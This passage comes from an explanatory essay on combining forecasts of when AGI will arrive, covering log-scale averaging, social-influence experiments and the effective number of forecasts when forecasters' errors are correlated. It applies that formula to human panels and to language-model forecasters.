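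Analysts can also put dates on a logarithmic scale, by taking the logarithm of the number of years from now to each date, so that errors are measured as ratios. If the true date is 2035, nine years from 2026, a forecast of 2030 makes the wait too short by a factor of 2.25, and a forecast of 2040 makes it too long by a factor of about 1.6. The 2030 forecast is therefore worse, although both miss by five years. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean of the waits. For forecasts of 2030, 2040 and 2050, that is 11 years, or 2037, compared with an ordinary average of 2040. Changing the starting year to 2020 moves the result to 2038.

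The identity holds exactly for the logarithms, but a different kind of shared error leaves the spread unchanged. Adding ten years to every forecast now shrinks the spread. Doubling every wait, which turns the three dates into 2034, 2054 and 2074, leaves the spread the same and moves the geometric mean to 2048. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends the identity to other ways of measuring error, provided that the error splits into a bias and a variance.

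The scale can matter a great deal when a few answers are very large. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions about Switzerland. These are the combined first answers to four of them:

| Question | True value | Mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
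| Length of the border with Italy (km) | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
| Growth in Zurich's population, 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 |
| Assaults, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

The ordinary mean was closer to the truth than an individual's answer in only 21% of cases, compared with 77% for the mean on the logarithmic scale. Skewed answers like these seem to be common. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, the first answers to 84% of 32 questions were consistent with a lognormal distribution, which becomes a symmetrical bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

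Even the more reliable averages show signs of shared error. The geometric mean and the median were both too low on all six Swiss questions, although the students had not yet seen anyone else's answers.

### Forecasters who see one another's answers

The Zurich experiment mainly tested how people revise their estimates when they learn what others answered. The students sat in separate cubicles, in twelve groups of twelve, and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's mean answer on two questions, everyone's answers on two others, and no information about the others' answers on the remaining two. The experimenters paid for answers close to the truth and gave no reward for agreeing.

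Seeing other people's answers sharply reduced the spread of the students' answers but did not significantly reduce the crowd's error. It also left the truth nearer the edge of the group's answers. A range around the middle answer had to extend about one answer further on each side to contain the truth than it did in groups that saw no one else's answers. The students nevertheless became more confident. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that even mild social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds.

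*Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) uses Page's identity to show that the change in average individual error equals the change in the crowd's error plus the change in spread. If the spread falls and the crowd's error stays the same, individuals must have become more accurate on average. Simon Farrell reanalysed the Zurich data in 2011 and found that they had. The crowd was no less accurate than before, but the narrower spread made it look much more certain than its accuracy justified.

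The same arithmetic applies to the forecasting tournament in which the standard deviation of superforecasters' AGI dates fell by 42%. The variance of those dates fell by about two thirds, so either the superforecasters became more accurate individually, or their average date moved further from the truth, or both.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that the crowd's estimate itself can improve. They recruited 1,360 people online and divided them into groups of 40. Participants looked at pictures and estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats, then had two chances to revise their answers. In 13 decentralised groups, each person saw the average answer of four others. In 13 centralised groups, one person was connected to everyone, and the others saw only that person's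 answer. In eight control groups, participants saw no one else's answers.

To compare questions, Becker and colleagues measured errors in standard deviations of the initial answers. In the decentralised groups, the standard deviation of the answers fell from 0.96 to 0.55 and the error of the mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62, with improvements in 12 of the 13 groups. The control groups' means barely changed. The decentralised groups probably improved because people whose first answers were more accurate revised them less, so the average moved towards their answers.

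Becker's (2018) dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, which includes this experiment, argues that the Zurich study was too small to detect such a gain. But the dissertation also reports a later experiment on financial forecasts, in which individuals improved and the group average did not. Individuals therefore seem to improve fairly dependably, and crowds much less so. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of social influence depends jointly on how centralised the group is and how its first answers are distributed.

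For AI timelines, the centralised groups may be the closer comparison, because many forecasters read the same report, much as the other 39 people all saw the central person's answer. The error of the mean fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when that answer was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it was on the other side. Across all the centralised groups, the standard deviation of the answers fell by 42%, almost exactly as much as in the decentralised ones.

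## How to calculate the effective number of forecasts

An expected squared error of 46 squared years is hard to interpret, so the effective number of forecasts expresses the same information as an equivalent number of independent forecasts. A short formula gives this number if the forecasters are unbiased, their errors all have the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ.

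The covariance of two such errors is ρσ². Putting this into the formula for bias, variance and covariance, with a bias of zero, gives

variance of the average = σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

An average of m independent forecasts of the same quality has a variance of σ²/m. The two averages are equally precise when m is

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived this result for experts' estimates in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They focused on normally distributed errors, but the variance calculation also works for other distributions. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) credit the same expression to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965.

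### The ceiling

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by n gives 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). As the number of forecasters grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero and the effective number rises towards 1/ρ, which it never exceeds.

| Forecasters | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.26 | 2.70 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 3.26 | 1.66 |
| 1,800 | 9.95 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| Ceiling (1/ρ) | 10 | 3.33 | 1.67 |

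About 1,800 people have forecast on Metaculus's AGI question. If each person's forecast is typically off by ten years and the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.3, the average forecast is typically off by 5.5 years, compared with less than three months if the errors were independent.

The effective number of forecasts has a ceiling because averaging reduces only the forecasts' individual errors, not the error they share. A correlation of 0.3 is equivalent to a shared error with 30% of the variance and individual errors with the other 70%. The formula is not exact for medians, but taking the median can't remove the shared error either.

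The effective number of forecasts approaches its ceiling quickly as forecasters are added. Reaching 90% of the ceiling takes 9(1 − ρ)/ρ forecasters, which is 81 when ρ is 0.1, 21 when it is 0.3 and 6 when it is 0.6. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviews early research that fits this pattern. Robin Hogarth recommended consulting between 6 and 20 forecasters, with more when they differ more. Robert Libby and Roger Blashfield found that most of the improvement came from the first two or three.

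Researchers have also applied the formula to AI systems. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) created ten judges by prompting each of five language models in two ways, then had them judge which of two AI responses was better. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 among three forecasting models and counts them as about 1.3 independent forecasters. However, 1.3 is the upper limit for any number of forecasters with that correlation, and the formula gives 1.2 for three.

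### Unequal weights

Metaculus often gives recent forecasts more weight, and an analyst may trust some people more than others. Suppose the weights w add up to 1. Everyone has the same shared error, so the weighted average has it too, and it still contributes ρσ² to the variance. The individual errors contribute (1 − ρ)σ² multiplied by Σw², the sum of the squared weights. The effective number is therefore

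1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)Σw²)

With equal weights, Σw² is 1/n and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If one of ten forecasters gets half the weight and the other nine share the rest equally, Σw² is 0.28. The effective number then falls from 10 to 3.6 if the errors are independent, but only from 2.7 to 2.0 if ρ is 0.3. In a large crowd with correlated errors, uneven weights have little effect. Suppose a platform weighted 1,800 forecasts so unevenly that Σw² rose to 0.02, the same as for 50 equally weighted people. At ρ = 0.3, the effective number would fall only from 3.3 to 3.2. The formula assumes everyone is equally accurate, so unequal weights can't raise the effective number, but in practice an analyst might have good reason to favour the more accurate forecasters.

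A simple average can give the original forecasts unequal weights if the forecasters consulted one another first. In *Combining Combined Forecasts*, Fernandes (2024) models experts who each average their own forecast with those of their contacts before an outsider averages the results. Take ten experts whose original errors are independent. If nine of them consult only the tenth, who consults all nine, the outsider's average gives the tenth expert's original forecast 46% of the weight and each of the others 6%. That average is only as precise as an average of 4.1 independent forecasts. If the ten instead form a circle and each consults two neighbours, every original forecast keeps a weight of 10% and the average loses no precision.

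The circle also shows that the effective number can fall because individual forecasts have improved. Each revised forecast averages three original ones, so its error variance is a third of what it was, but neighbours' errors are now correlated. The average of all the forecasts has not changed, but the effective number, which compares that average with a single forecast, has fallen from 10 to 3.3 because each single forecast is now more accurate.

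The effective number can also rise because the forecasters got worse. Suppose ten forecasters have a shared error and individual errors, each with a variance of 50. Then ρ is 0.5, the effective number is 1.8 and the average has a variance of 55. If the forecasters become careless and the variance of their individual errors triples, ρ falls to 0.25 and the effective number rises to 3.1, but the variance of the average rises to 65. Hossain and colleagues saw something similar when they combined different kinds of judge. Three leading models from different companies had an effective number of only 1.4, and their majority vote was right 93% of the time. A mixed panel of eleven, including weaker models, had an effective number of 3.8 but was right slightly less often, 92% of the time.

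### Groups of forecasters

Errors are often correlated within clusters of forecasters, such as people who use the same model or work at the same organisation. *Combining Economic Forecasts* (Clemen and Winkler, 1986) suggests that an analyst who combines different types of forecast could treat the forecasters as interchangeable only within each type.

If there are k groups of m people, with an error correlation of r within each group and none between groups, the groups' averages are independent of one another. The effective number for the whole crowd is then k times that of one group:

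k × m/(1 + (m − 1)r)

With k groups and a correlation of r within each group, the effective number of forecasts cannot exceed k/r, however large the groups are. The thousand forecasters in teams of ten from the discussion of Pivato's theorem, with a correlation of 0.5 within teams, are equivalent to 182 independent forecasters. If 1,800 people are split evenly among six schools of thought, each with an internal correlation of 0.6, they are equivalent to 10 independent forecasters, compared with 1.7 if they all belonged to one school. Doubling the membership of every school would add almost nothing to the effective number, but adding a seventh school of the same size would increase it by 1.7.

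Real schools probably share some evidence with one another. If the correlation between members of different schools is b, the effective number is

km/(1 + (m − 1)r + (k − 1)mb)

With b = 0.2, the six schools are equivalent to only 3.7 independent forecasters instead of 10, and any number of schools would be equivalent to at most 1/b, or 5.

When the groups differ in size, extra forecasts can make a simple average less precise. Suppose 90 out of 100 forecasters rely on one report and their errors have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, while the other ten forecasters' errors are independent of everyone else's. The average correlation over all pairs is 0.49, so the original formula gives an effective number of 2.0. The ten independent forecasters alone would have an effective number of 10. An analyst can avoid this loss by giving the report's readers less weight.

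An analyst needs only the average correlation to calculate the precision of a simple average of equally accurate forecasts, but that correlation is less informative about votes. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

### Where the correlation comes from

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, use a model to explain the correlation between experts' judgements. All experts in the model can use the same cues, which are pieces of evidence such as medical test results or economic indicators. Each expert's judgement is a weighted average of the cues plus personal noise. The weights add up to 1, all cues have the same variance, and every pair of cues has the same correlation c.

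For two experts who are equally noisy and spread their weights equally widely, the correlation between their judgements is

[c + (1 − c)A] / {[c + (1 − c)B] × (1 + δ)}

Here A measures how similar the two experts' weights are. It is the sum, over all cues, of the products of their weights. B is the sum of one expert's squared weights. The noise ratio δ is the variance of an expert's noise divided by the variance their judgements would have without noise.

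Suppose that each expert averages two cues and that δ is 0.25. B is then 0.5, and A is 0, 0.25 or 0.5, depending on whether the experts have no cues, one cue or both cues in common. The correlations between their judgements are:

| Correlation between cues | No cue in common | One in common | Both in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

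Experts who use different cues make uncorrelated forecasts if the cues are unrelated, but their choice of cues hardly matters if the cues are closely related. Broomell and Budescu find that, under most realistic conditions, the correlation between cues affects the correlation between experts more than the similarity of the experts' weights does, and that this difference grows with the number of cues. Noise lowers the correlation between experts, but Broomell and Budescu remark that no reasonable person would seek out unreliable experts for that reason.

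Choosing AI forecasters who study different things may not make their forecasts independent. Spending on AI, the computation developers use for training, and benchmark scores have tended to rise together. Forecasts from someone who studies spending and someone who studies benchmarks may therefore be more closely correlated than one would expect from their different sources.

Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 fantasy baseball enthusiasts, who estimated the value of unnamed players from four or five statistics. The enthusiasts rated 20 of the players twice, a few days apart, which let the researchers measure personal noise.

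| Number of cues | Average correlation between cues | Predicted correlation between judges | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The predictions are close and in the right order, even where a group with less correlated cues agreed more. However, the researchers had estimated the weights and the noise from the participants' own answers. The test therefore supports the model's account of how the factors combine, but is weaker evidence that anyone could predict a correlation in advance.

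### Correlated judgements and correlated errors

The correlations Broomell and Budescu collect from earlier studies are high. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated yearly advertising sales for 1965 to 1978 from five figures, and their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60. In other fields, the correlations range from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economics and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports.

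An analyst should not put these numbers straight into the effective-number formula, because it requires correlations between errors and the *Time* figure is a correlation between judgements. Two managers' sales estimates may rise and fall together because actual sales do. If their errors are unrelated, and typically half as large as the variation in actual sales, their estimates still have a correlation of 0.8. Errors can also be more correlated than judgements. Two people who guess at random have uncorrelated judgements, but both tend to be too low when the true figure is unusually high. If their guesses vary as much as the truth does, their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

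When the true answers are known, the correlation between two judges' answers can be converted into something close to the correlation between their errors. If the judges have a correlation of r with each other and each has a correlation of v with the truth, their correlation with the truth held fixed is (r − v²)/(1 − v²). In the baseball study, r averaged about 0.75 and v was 0.66, which gives roughly 0.56. The same calculation can't be done for AGI forecasts because v is unknown.

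The economics figures, unlike the *Time* figure, are correlations between errors. Clemen and Winkler (1986) calculated them from four prominent econometric models' forecasts of US gross national product (GNP) growth between 1971 and 1982. For forecasts of nominal GNP one quarter ahead, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.86, so by the formula the four models are worth 1.12 independent ones. The actual gain from averaging was close to this. The models' mean squared errors averaged 20.1, and the mean squared error of their simple average was 18.2, a ratio of 1.11. For real GNP, the formula gives 1.12 and the actual ratio was 1.13.

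### Correlation for an event that happens once

An error correlation for GNP forecasts describes dozens of quarters, but AGI will have only one arrival date.

The experiment by Fortuna and Bertalanič shows what ρ can mean in such a case. They gave 15 language models 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates, and collected about 350 answers from each model to each question. On any one question, a model's answers scattered almost independently around their average, but that average was usually wrong, by a different amount on each question. Across all the questions, two answers from the same model therefore had an error correlation of about 0.91, and thirty answers were worth only 1.1 independent ones. The shared error on each question is a fixed number, so it produces a correlation only across many questions, or for someone who doesn't know its size or direction.

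For AGI, ρ therefore describes the analyst's uncertainty about the forecasters' errors. To choose a value, the analyst can imagine learning that one forecaster was ten years too early, then estimate how early another was. If the errors are roughly normal with the same variance, an answer of three years corresponds to ρ = 0.3.

It may be easier to think about the size of the shared error directly. If the shared error has a standard deviation of s years and the individual errors have one of t years, then

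ρ = s²/(s² + t²)

The spread of the forecasts is evidence about t, but the analyst has to judge s. For a very large crowd with t = 10, the results are:

| Analyst's standard deviation for the shared error (s) | ρ | Effective number | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.2 | 5 | 5 years |
| 10 years | 0.5 | 2 | 10 years |
| 20 years | 0.8 | 1.25 | 20 years |

The typical error of a very large crowd's average is s. Anyone who states an effective number for such a crowd is therefore also claiming something about how wrong the forecasters could all be together.

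Two analysts can reasonably choose different values of s, and each may revise theirs after learning more. Someone who checks a widely used report and finds its reasoning sound should lower s, even if the forecasts and the forecasters stay the same. Resolved questions provide some evidence about ρ, but applying it to AGI still requires judgement. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports experiments on how well people judge correlations. Asking people for a correlation directly gave less variable answers than deriving it from their answers to other kinds of question, and averaging one person's estimates from several methods could improve them.

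In a large crowd, halving ρ roughly doubles the effective number. Robert Winkler noted in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to dependence. An analyst who is unsure of ρ can calculate the result for several values and report the range, which is more honest than reporting a single figure. If ρ could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, for example, a crowd of 1,800 is worth between two and five independent forecasters.

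### Bias

The effective number measures precision, meaning how much the average would vary around its own expected value. It takes no account of bias, because the derivation set bias to zero. If the forecasters are biased by b years on average, the expected squared error is

b² + σ²/(effective number)

If the 1,800 forecasters are unbiased, each typically errs by ten years, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, then their average typically errs by 5.5 years. A shared tendency to forecast eight years too late raises the average's expected squared error from 30 to 94 and its typical error to 9.7 years, but the effective number of forecasts stays at 3.3.

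If an analyst knows the size and direction of a bias, they can subtract it from the average. If they suspect a bias but can't tell its direction, they should include it in s, which raises ρ. Doing both for the same bias would count it twice.

Correcting a known bias does not remove the rest of the shared error. When Fortuna and Bertalanič recalibrated their models using questions with known answers, they removed each model's overall bias but not the shared error specific to each question. A correction can also make forecasts less accurate if the apparent bias is mostly chance. When Clemen and Winkler adjusted the GNP forecasts for their average past errors, the combined forecasts became slightly worse.

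Evidence that most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress is some reason to move an average AGI date earlier. But an analyst may not be able to convert an error on benchmark questions eighteen months ahead into a number of years for AGI. After moving the date, the analyst should still allow for error in the correction, because every forecast in the average would share that error too.

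## Measuring how far forecasters' errors are correlated

The formula for the effective number of forecasts needs a value for ρ, which analysts can't calculate from AGI forecasts until they know the forecasts' errors. For now, they have to estimate it from other evidence, such as the forecasters' record on questions with known answers, how their predicted AGI dates change over time, or their results on short-term questions about AI.

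### Expert panels with known answers

The most direct method is to give the same people many questions with known answers and correlate their errors. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, did this for panels of experts that Delft University of Technology had consulted. They scored each expert's median estimate only by whether it was above (+1) or below (−1) the truth, then correlated the scores. Ignoring the size of the errors lets an analyst pool questions in different units.

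In a panel of eight experts on how released material disperses, the average correlation between two experts' errors was 0.55, and the pairs ranged from 0.23 to 0.76. On 10 of the 23 test questions, all eight experts' medians fell on the same side of the true value. If the experts had been independent but had the same individual tendencies to guess high or low, the expected number of such questions would have been less than one.

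Ignoring the size of the errors makes the correlation look smaller. If errors are normally distributed and as likely to be positive as negative, a correlation of r between these scores corresponds to a correlation of sin(πr/2) between the errors themselves. For this panel, that raises the correlation from 0.55 to about 0.76, which makes the eight experts equivalent to 1.3 independent ones rather than 1.6. Like correlations usually do, the method also misses shared bias, and all eight experts forecast too low more often than too high.

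Kallen and Cooke also tested whether each panel's pattern of scores could have come from independent experts. They could rule this out for only about half the panels, and thought many people might have expected stronger evidence of dependence. The small number of test questions for some panels seems to explain much of this result. The test rejected independence for 11 of the 12 panels with at least 15 questions, but for only one of the 14 panels with fewer. The exception among the 12 was a panel of five property investors who forecast Dutch office rents, and even their scores had an average correlation of 0.32 on the 16 original questions.

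A short track record therefore gives only an imprecise estimate of ρ. If two forecasters have answered 38 questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the usual 95% confidence interval for ρ runs from 0.21 to 0.71. The corresponding ceiling on the effective number of forecasts runs from 4.7 down to 1.4.

### Three language models on Metaculus

Theodor Spiro measured error correlations between AI systems in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had resolved between 2019 and 2025, along with each question's background text, and asked for the probability of a yes. Spiro defined the error as the stated probability minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0.

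The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and each model's errors had a correlation of about 0.75 with Gemini's, so the mean was 0.77. Some questions had resolved before the models' training ended, so the answers may have been in the training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models gave the correct outcome a probability near 100%. Without those questions, the mean correlation was 0.78.

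Spiro concludes that the three models act almost as a single forecaster, and contrasts them with people, whose errors are supposedly correlated at 0.1 to 0.3. But the 0.77 reflects more than shared mistakes.

### How yes-or-no outcomes raise the correlation

On a yes-or-no question, everyone who isn't certain errs in the same direction. If the answer is yes, all of their forecasts are too low, a 60% forecast by 40 points and a 90% forecast by 10. Their errors are therefore correlated across questions, even if the forecasters have nothing in common except the outcome.

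Suppose half of all questions resolve yes. Two forecasters each have a private clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and the clues go wrong independently. Each forecaster says 70% when their clue points to yes and 30% when it points to no, which is what the clue justifies. Their forecasts are independent given the true answer, as averaging requires, but their errors have a correlation of 0.84. On average, both forecasts are 42 points too low when the answer is yes and 42 points too high when it is no. This shared error accounts for 84% of the variance of each forecaster's error.

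If the clue is right with probability a, the correlation is 4a(1 − a):

| How often each clue is right | Error correlation between independent forecasters |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.96 |
| 70% | 0.84 |
| 80% | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.36 |

So a better benchmark than zero for a measured correlation is the correlation expected from forecasters who are well calibrated and whose information is independent given the outcome. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. The expected correlation is their Brier score (the mean squared error of their probabilities) divided by the Brier score of someone who always forecasts the overall frequency of yes outcomes.

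Spiro's three models had an average Brier score of 0.175. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the benchmark is 0.70 if half the questions resolved yes. The comparison is rough because the models weren't well calibrated and tended to overstate the chance of yes. Still, much of the 0.77 correlation could have arisen without any shared mistake.

The low effective number implied by such a correlation is correct for a simple average, but it can understate how much the forecasters collectively know. If three people with independent 70% clues all say 70%, their average is 70%, although the three clues together justify 93%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives the example of a coin that may have two heads. Two people each see a flip come up heads, and each puts the chance of a two-headed coin at two thirds.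 The best combined estimate is still two thirds if they saw the same flip, but it rises to four fifths if they saw separate flips.

Forecasts of dates have the same problem. Suppose unforeseeable wars, laws and discoveries shift the arrival of AGI with a standard deviation of eight years, and each forecaster adds an independent error with a standard deviation of six years. Any two forecasters' errors then have a correlation of 64/(64 + 36), or 0.64. This is the right figure for estimating how far the average forecast is likely to be from the actual date, because unforeseeable events contribute to that error. But it is not evidence that the forecasters rely on the same sources, and recruiting forecasters with different sources would not lower it.

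Questions about fixed facts avoid the problem, because chance can't change the answer after the forecast. Fortuna and Bertalanič had language models estimate fixed quantities and found that single answers from different models still had error correlations of 0.37 to 0.60, depending on the analysis. Mistakes in the answer key could cause this by making every model look wrong on the same questions. However, an audit flagged only 5.5% of the questions as possible key errors, and removing them changed the models' shared error by about 5%. The rest of the shared error must have another cause, which Fortuna and Bertalanič don't identify.

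Another approach is to look only at questions that both forecasters got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) counts how often two models that both miss a multiple-choice question pick the same wrong answer. The rate was substantially higher for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. But some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and accurate models may pick the same one for that reason. The method also doesn't work on yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers are always the same.

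### How correlated human forecasters are

Spiro credits the range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people to a 2014 paper by Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick. Their unpublished 2012 draft on the same theme, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, reports how much averaging reduces error instead of how correlated the errors are, but its results point to higher correlations. In 40 sets of laboratory estimates of things like temperatures and prices, the group average had an absolute error 37% smaller than a typical member's. For professional economists' forecasts of six US indicators six months ahead, the reduction was only 21%.

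If everyone is equally accurate and the errors are normally distributed, these reductions imply a ρ of roughly 0.5 for the laboratory estimates and 0.8 for the economists. Both figures count shared bias as correlation. The economists' figure also includes economic surprises that nobody could have foreseen, and it is close to the 0.86 that Clemen and Winkler measured for econometric models. The range of 0.1 to 0.3 is best treated as unconfirmed, and so is Spiro's statement that language models' errors are three to five times as correlated as people's.

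Epidemic models also make correlated errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) estimates that combining 28 models of COVID-19 cases and deaths would have beaten a simple baseline by 97% if their errors had been independent and unbiased. The actual improvement was 34%. When the researchers sorted a larger set of models into 20 clusters, one cluster still contained 14 models with an average correlation of 0.86.

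### Newer AI forecasters

The models in Spiro's study date from 2024, and AI forecasters have improved greatly since then. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably caught up with elite human forecasters on the institute's own test. Metaculus had 173 bots in its spring 2026 tournament, including 62 that it ran itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that an AI forecaster is usually a commercial model like ChatGPT or Claude with added software that guides its research. The 173 bots therefore probably depend on a much smaller number of underlying models.

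Newer studies suggest that leading models still add little to one another, though none gives a figure directly comparable to Spiro's. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on 113 Metaculus questions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar probabilities, while Grok 4 and a model trained specifically for forecasting differed more. The researchers then searched for the best combination of five forecasts. Leaving out Grok 4, which was only third best on its own, lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where constant answers of 50% score 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points. The researchers, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, chose and scored the combination on the same questions, and they caution that the exact numbers are only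 indicative.

In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. This measures the correlation between their forecasts rather than their errors, and any competent forecasters would mostly agree on which team is the favourite. Averaging the seven forecasts improved on a typical model's Brier score by only about 1%, but football results depend so much on chance that even models with unrelated errors could not have gained much. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the average of four models had a Brier score of 0.219, no better than the best single model's 0.217. Prices on a prediction market, where people bet on events, scored 0.176.

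Some AI forecasters make different mistakes. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, divided 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping groups and looked for pairs of weaker models that could match the group's strongest model. They found such a pair in 11 of the 16 groups. With about 70 pairs to choose from in each group, a few may have succeeded by luck, but pairs could hardly match the strongest model if all the models made the same errors. Adding more models to a pair did not consistently help.

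*TimeSeek* (2026) compares ten models with market prices and correlates the size of their errors, ignoring direction. In the example with 70% clues, this measure would give a correlation of zero, so it avoids much of the inflation that yes-or-no outcomes cause. The correlations were between 0.19 and 0.41, partly perhaps because some questions were harder for all the models.

How closely AI forecasts track human ones may also depend on what the AI reads. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it sells human forecasts, but the mechanism is plausible. An AI that starts from the market price also starts with the market's errors, so averaging the two forecasts counts those errors twice.

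Long-range questions are harder to judge. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters for the chance that respiratory infections in the US will halve by 2040, and got answers of 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5–10%. Their agreement could reflect shared knowledge or a shared mistake.

### Forecasts that move together

The errors in AGI forecasts aren't known yet, but an analyst can check whether forecasters revise their dates in the same direction. A compilation from April 2026 includes forecasts from well-known people who had each given at least two dates under roughly similar definitions of AGI. Everyone in it who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. During 2025, most had moved theirs later, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier that year.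 The compiler had to judge which definitions were similar enough, and rounded the time of each forecast to one of four dates.

Forecasters' dates can move together without herding, because people who reason well from the same public news also move together. If all the large AI companies stopped training new models for two years, every forecaster should push their date back, perhaps by about two years. Their revisions would be almost perfectly correlated, but their remaining errors could still be unrelated. Before the news, everyone's date would have been too early for the same reason, so the joint revision would have removed a shared error.

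Plenty of public news in early 2026 gave anyone following it good reason to expect faster progress. For example, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* describes its author's mid-January prediction of how long a software task AI would be able to complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year. By early March, the prediction already looked clearly too low. But the direction of forecasters' revisions doesn't show whether they moved their AGI dates by the right amount.

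To separate these explanations, Spiro took 179 resolved Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and compared the community's forecasts from just before that month with its forecasts from early February 2023. The community had tended to move towards the answers that the three language models later gave, with a correlation of 0.20. But it had also moved towards the eventual outcomes, as forecasters should when they learn more. After allowing for this, Spiro estimated that the community had moved only about 2% of the distance to the models' answers (95% confidence interval −3% to 7%).

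This is weak evidence that AI has no influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the estimate. It also covered only the first few months after ChatGPT's release, before the models that supplied the answers existed. In addition, Metaculus publishes a median, which hardly moves if only a few people copy an AI.

The models may instead have learned their biases from text that people wrote. The topics on which the Metaculus community most overestimated the chance of yes before November 2022 were largely those on which the models later did the same, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. On technology questions, both the community and the models were too high by about 25 percentage points. However, the technology figure comes from only 16 questions, and the resemblance disappeared on questions that resolved later, although that change could easily be due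 to chance.

Nobody can apply Spiro's correction to AGI dates, because it requires knowing the outcome. A weaker test is to look for reversals in the forecasts. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence can't predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would make it now. If a group regularly moves its forecasts earlier after one kind of news and then moves them back, its members are probably overreacting together and so share an error. The forecasters in the compilation mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Three movements are too few to tell whether the forecasters overreacted or progress really slowed and then sped up.

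### Short-term AI questions as a substitute

Questions about AI progress over the next year or two are closer to AI timelines than questions about football or office rents, and they resolve soon enough to score. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people in 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved by mid-2025, and that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

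Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that language models actually achieved on three tests:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

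Both groups expected too little progress on all three tests, which suggests a shared error, although giving a 20% probability to something that then happens isn't necessarily a mistake. Missing on all three tests is only a little more informative than missing on one, because the same improvement in language models raised all three scores.

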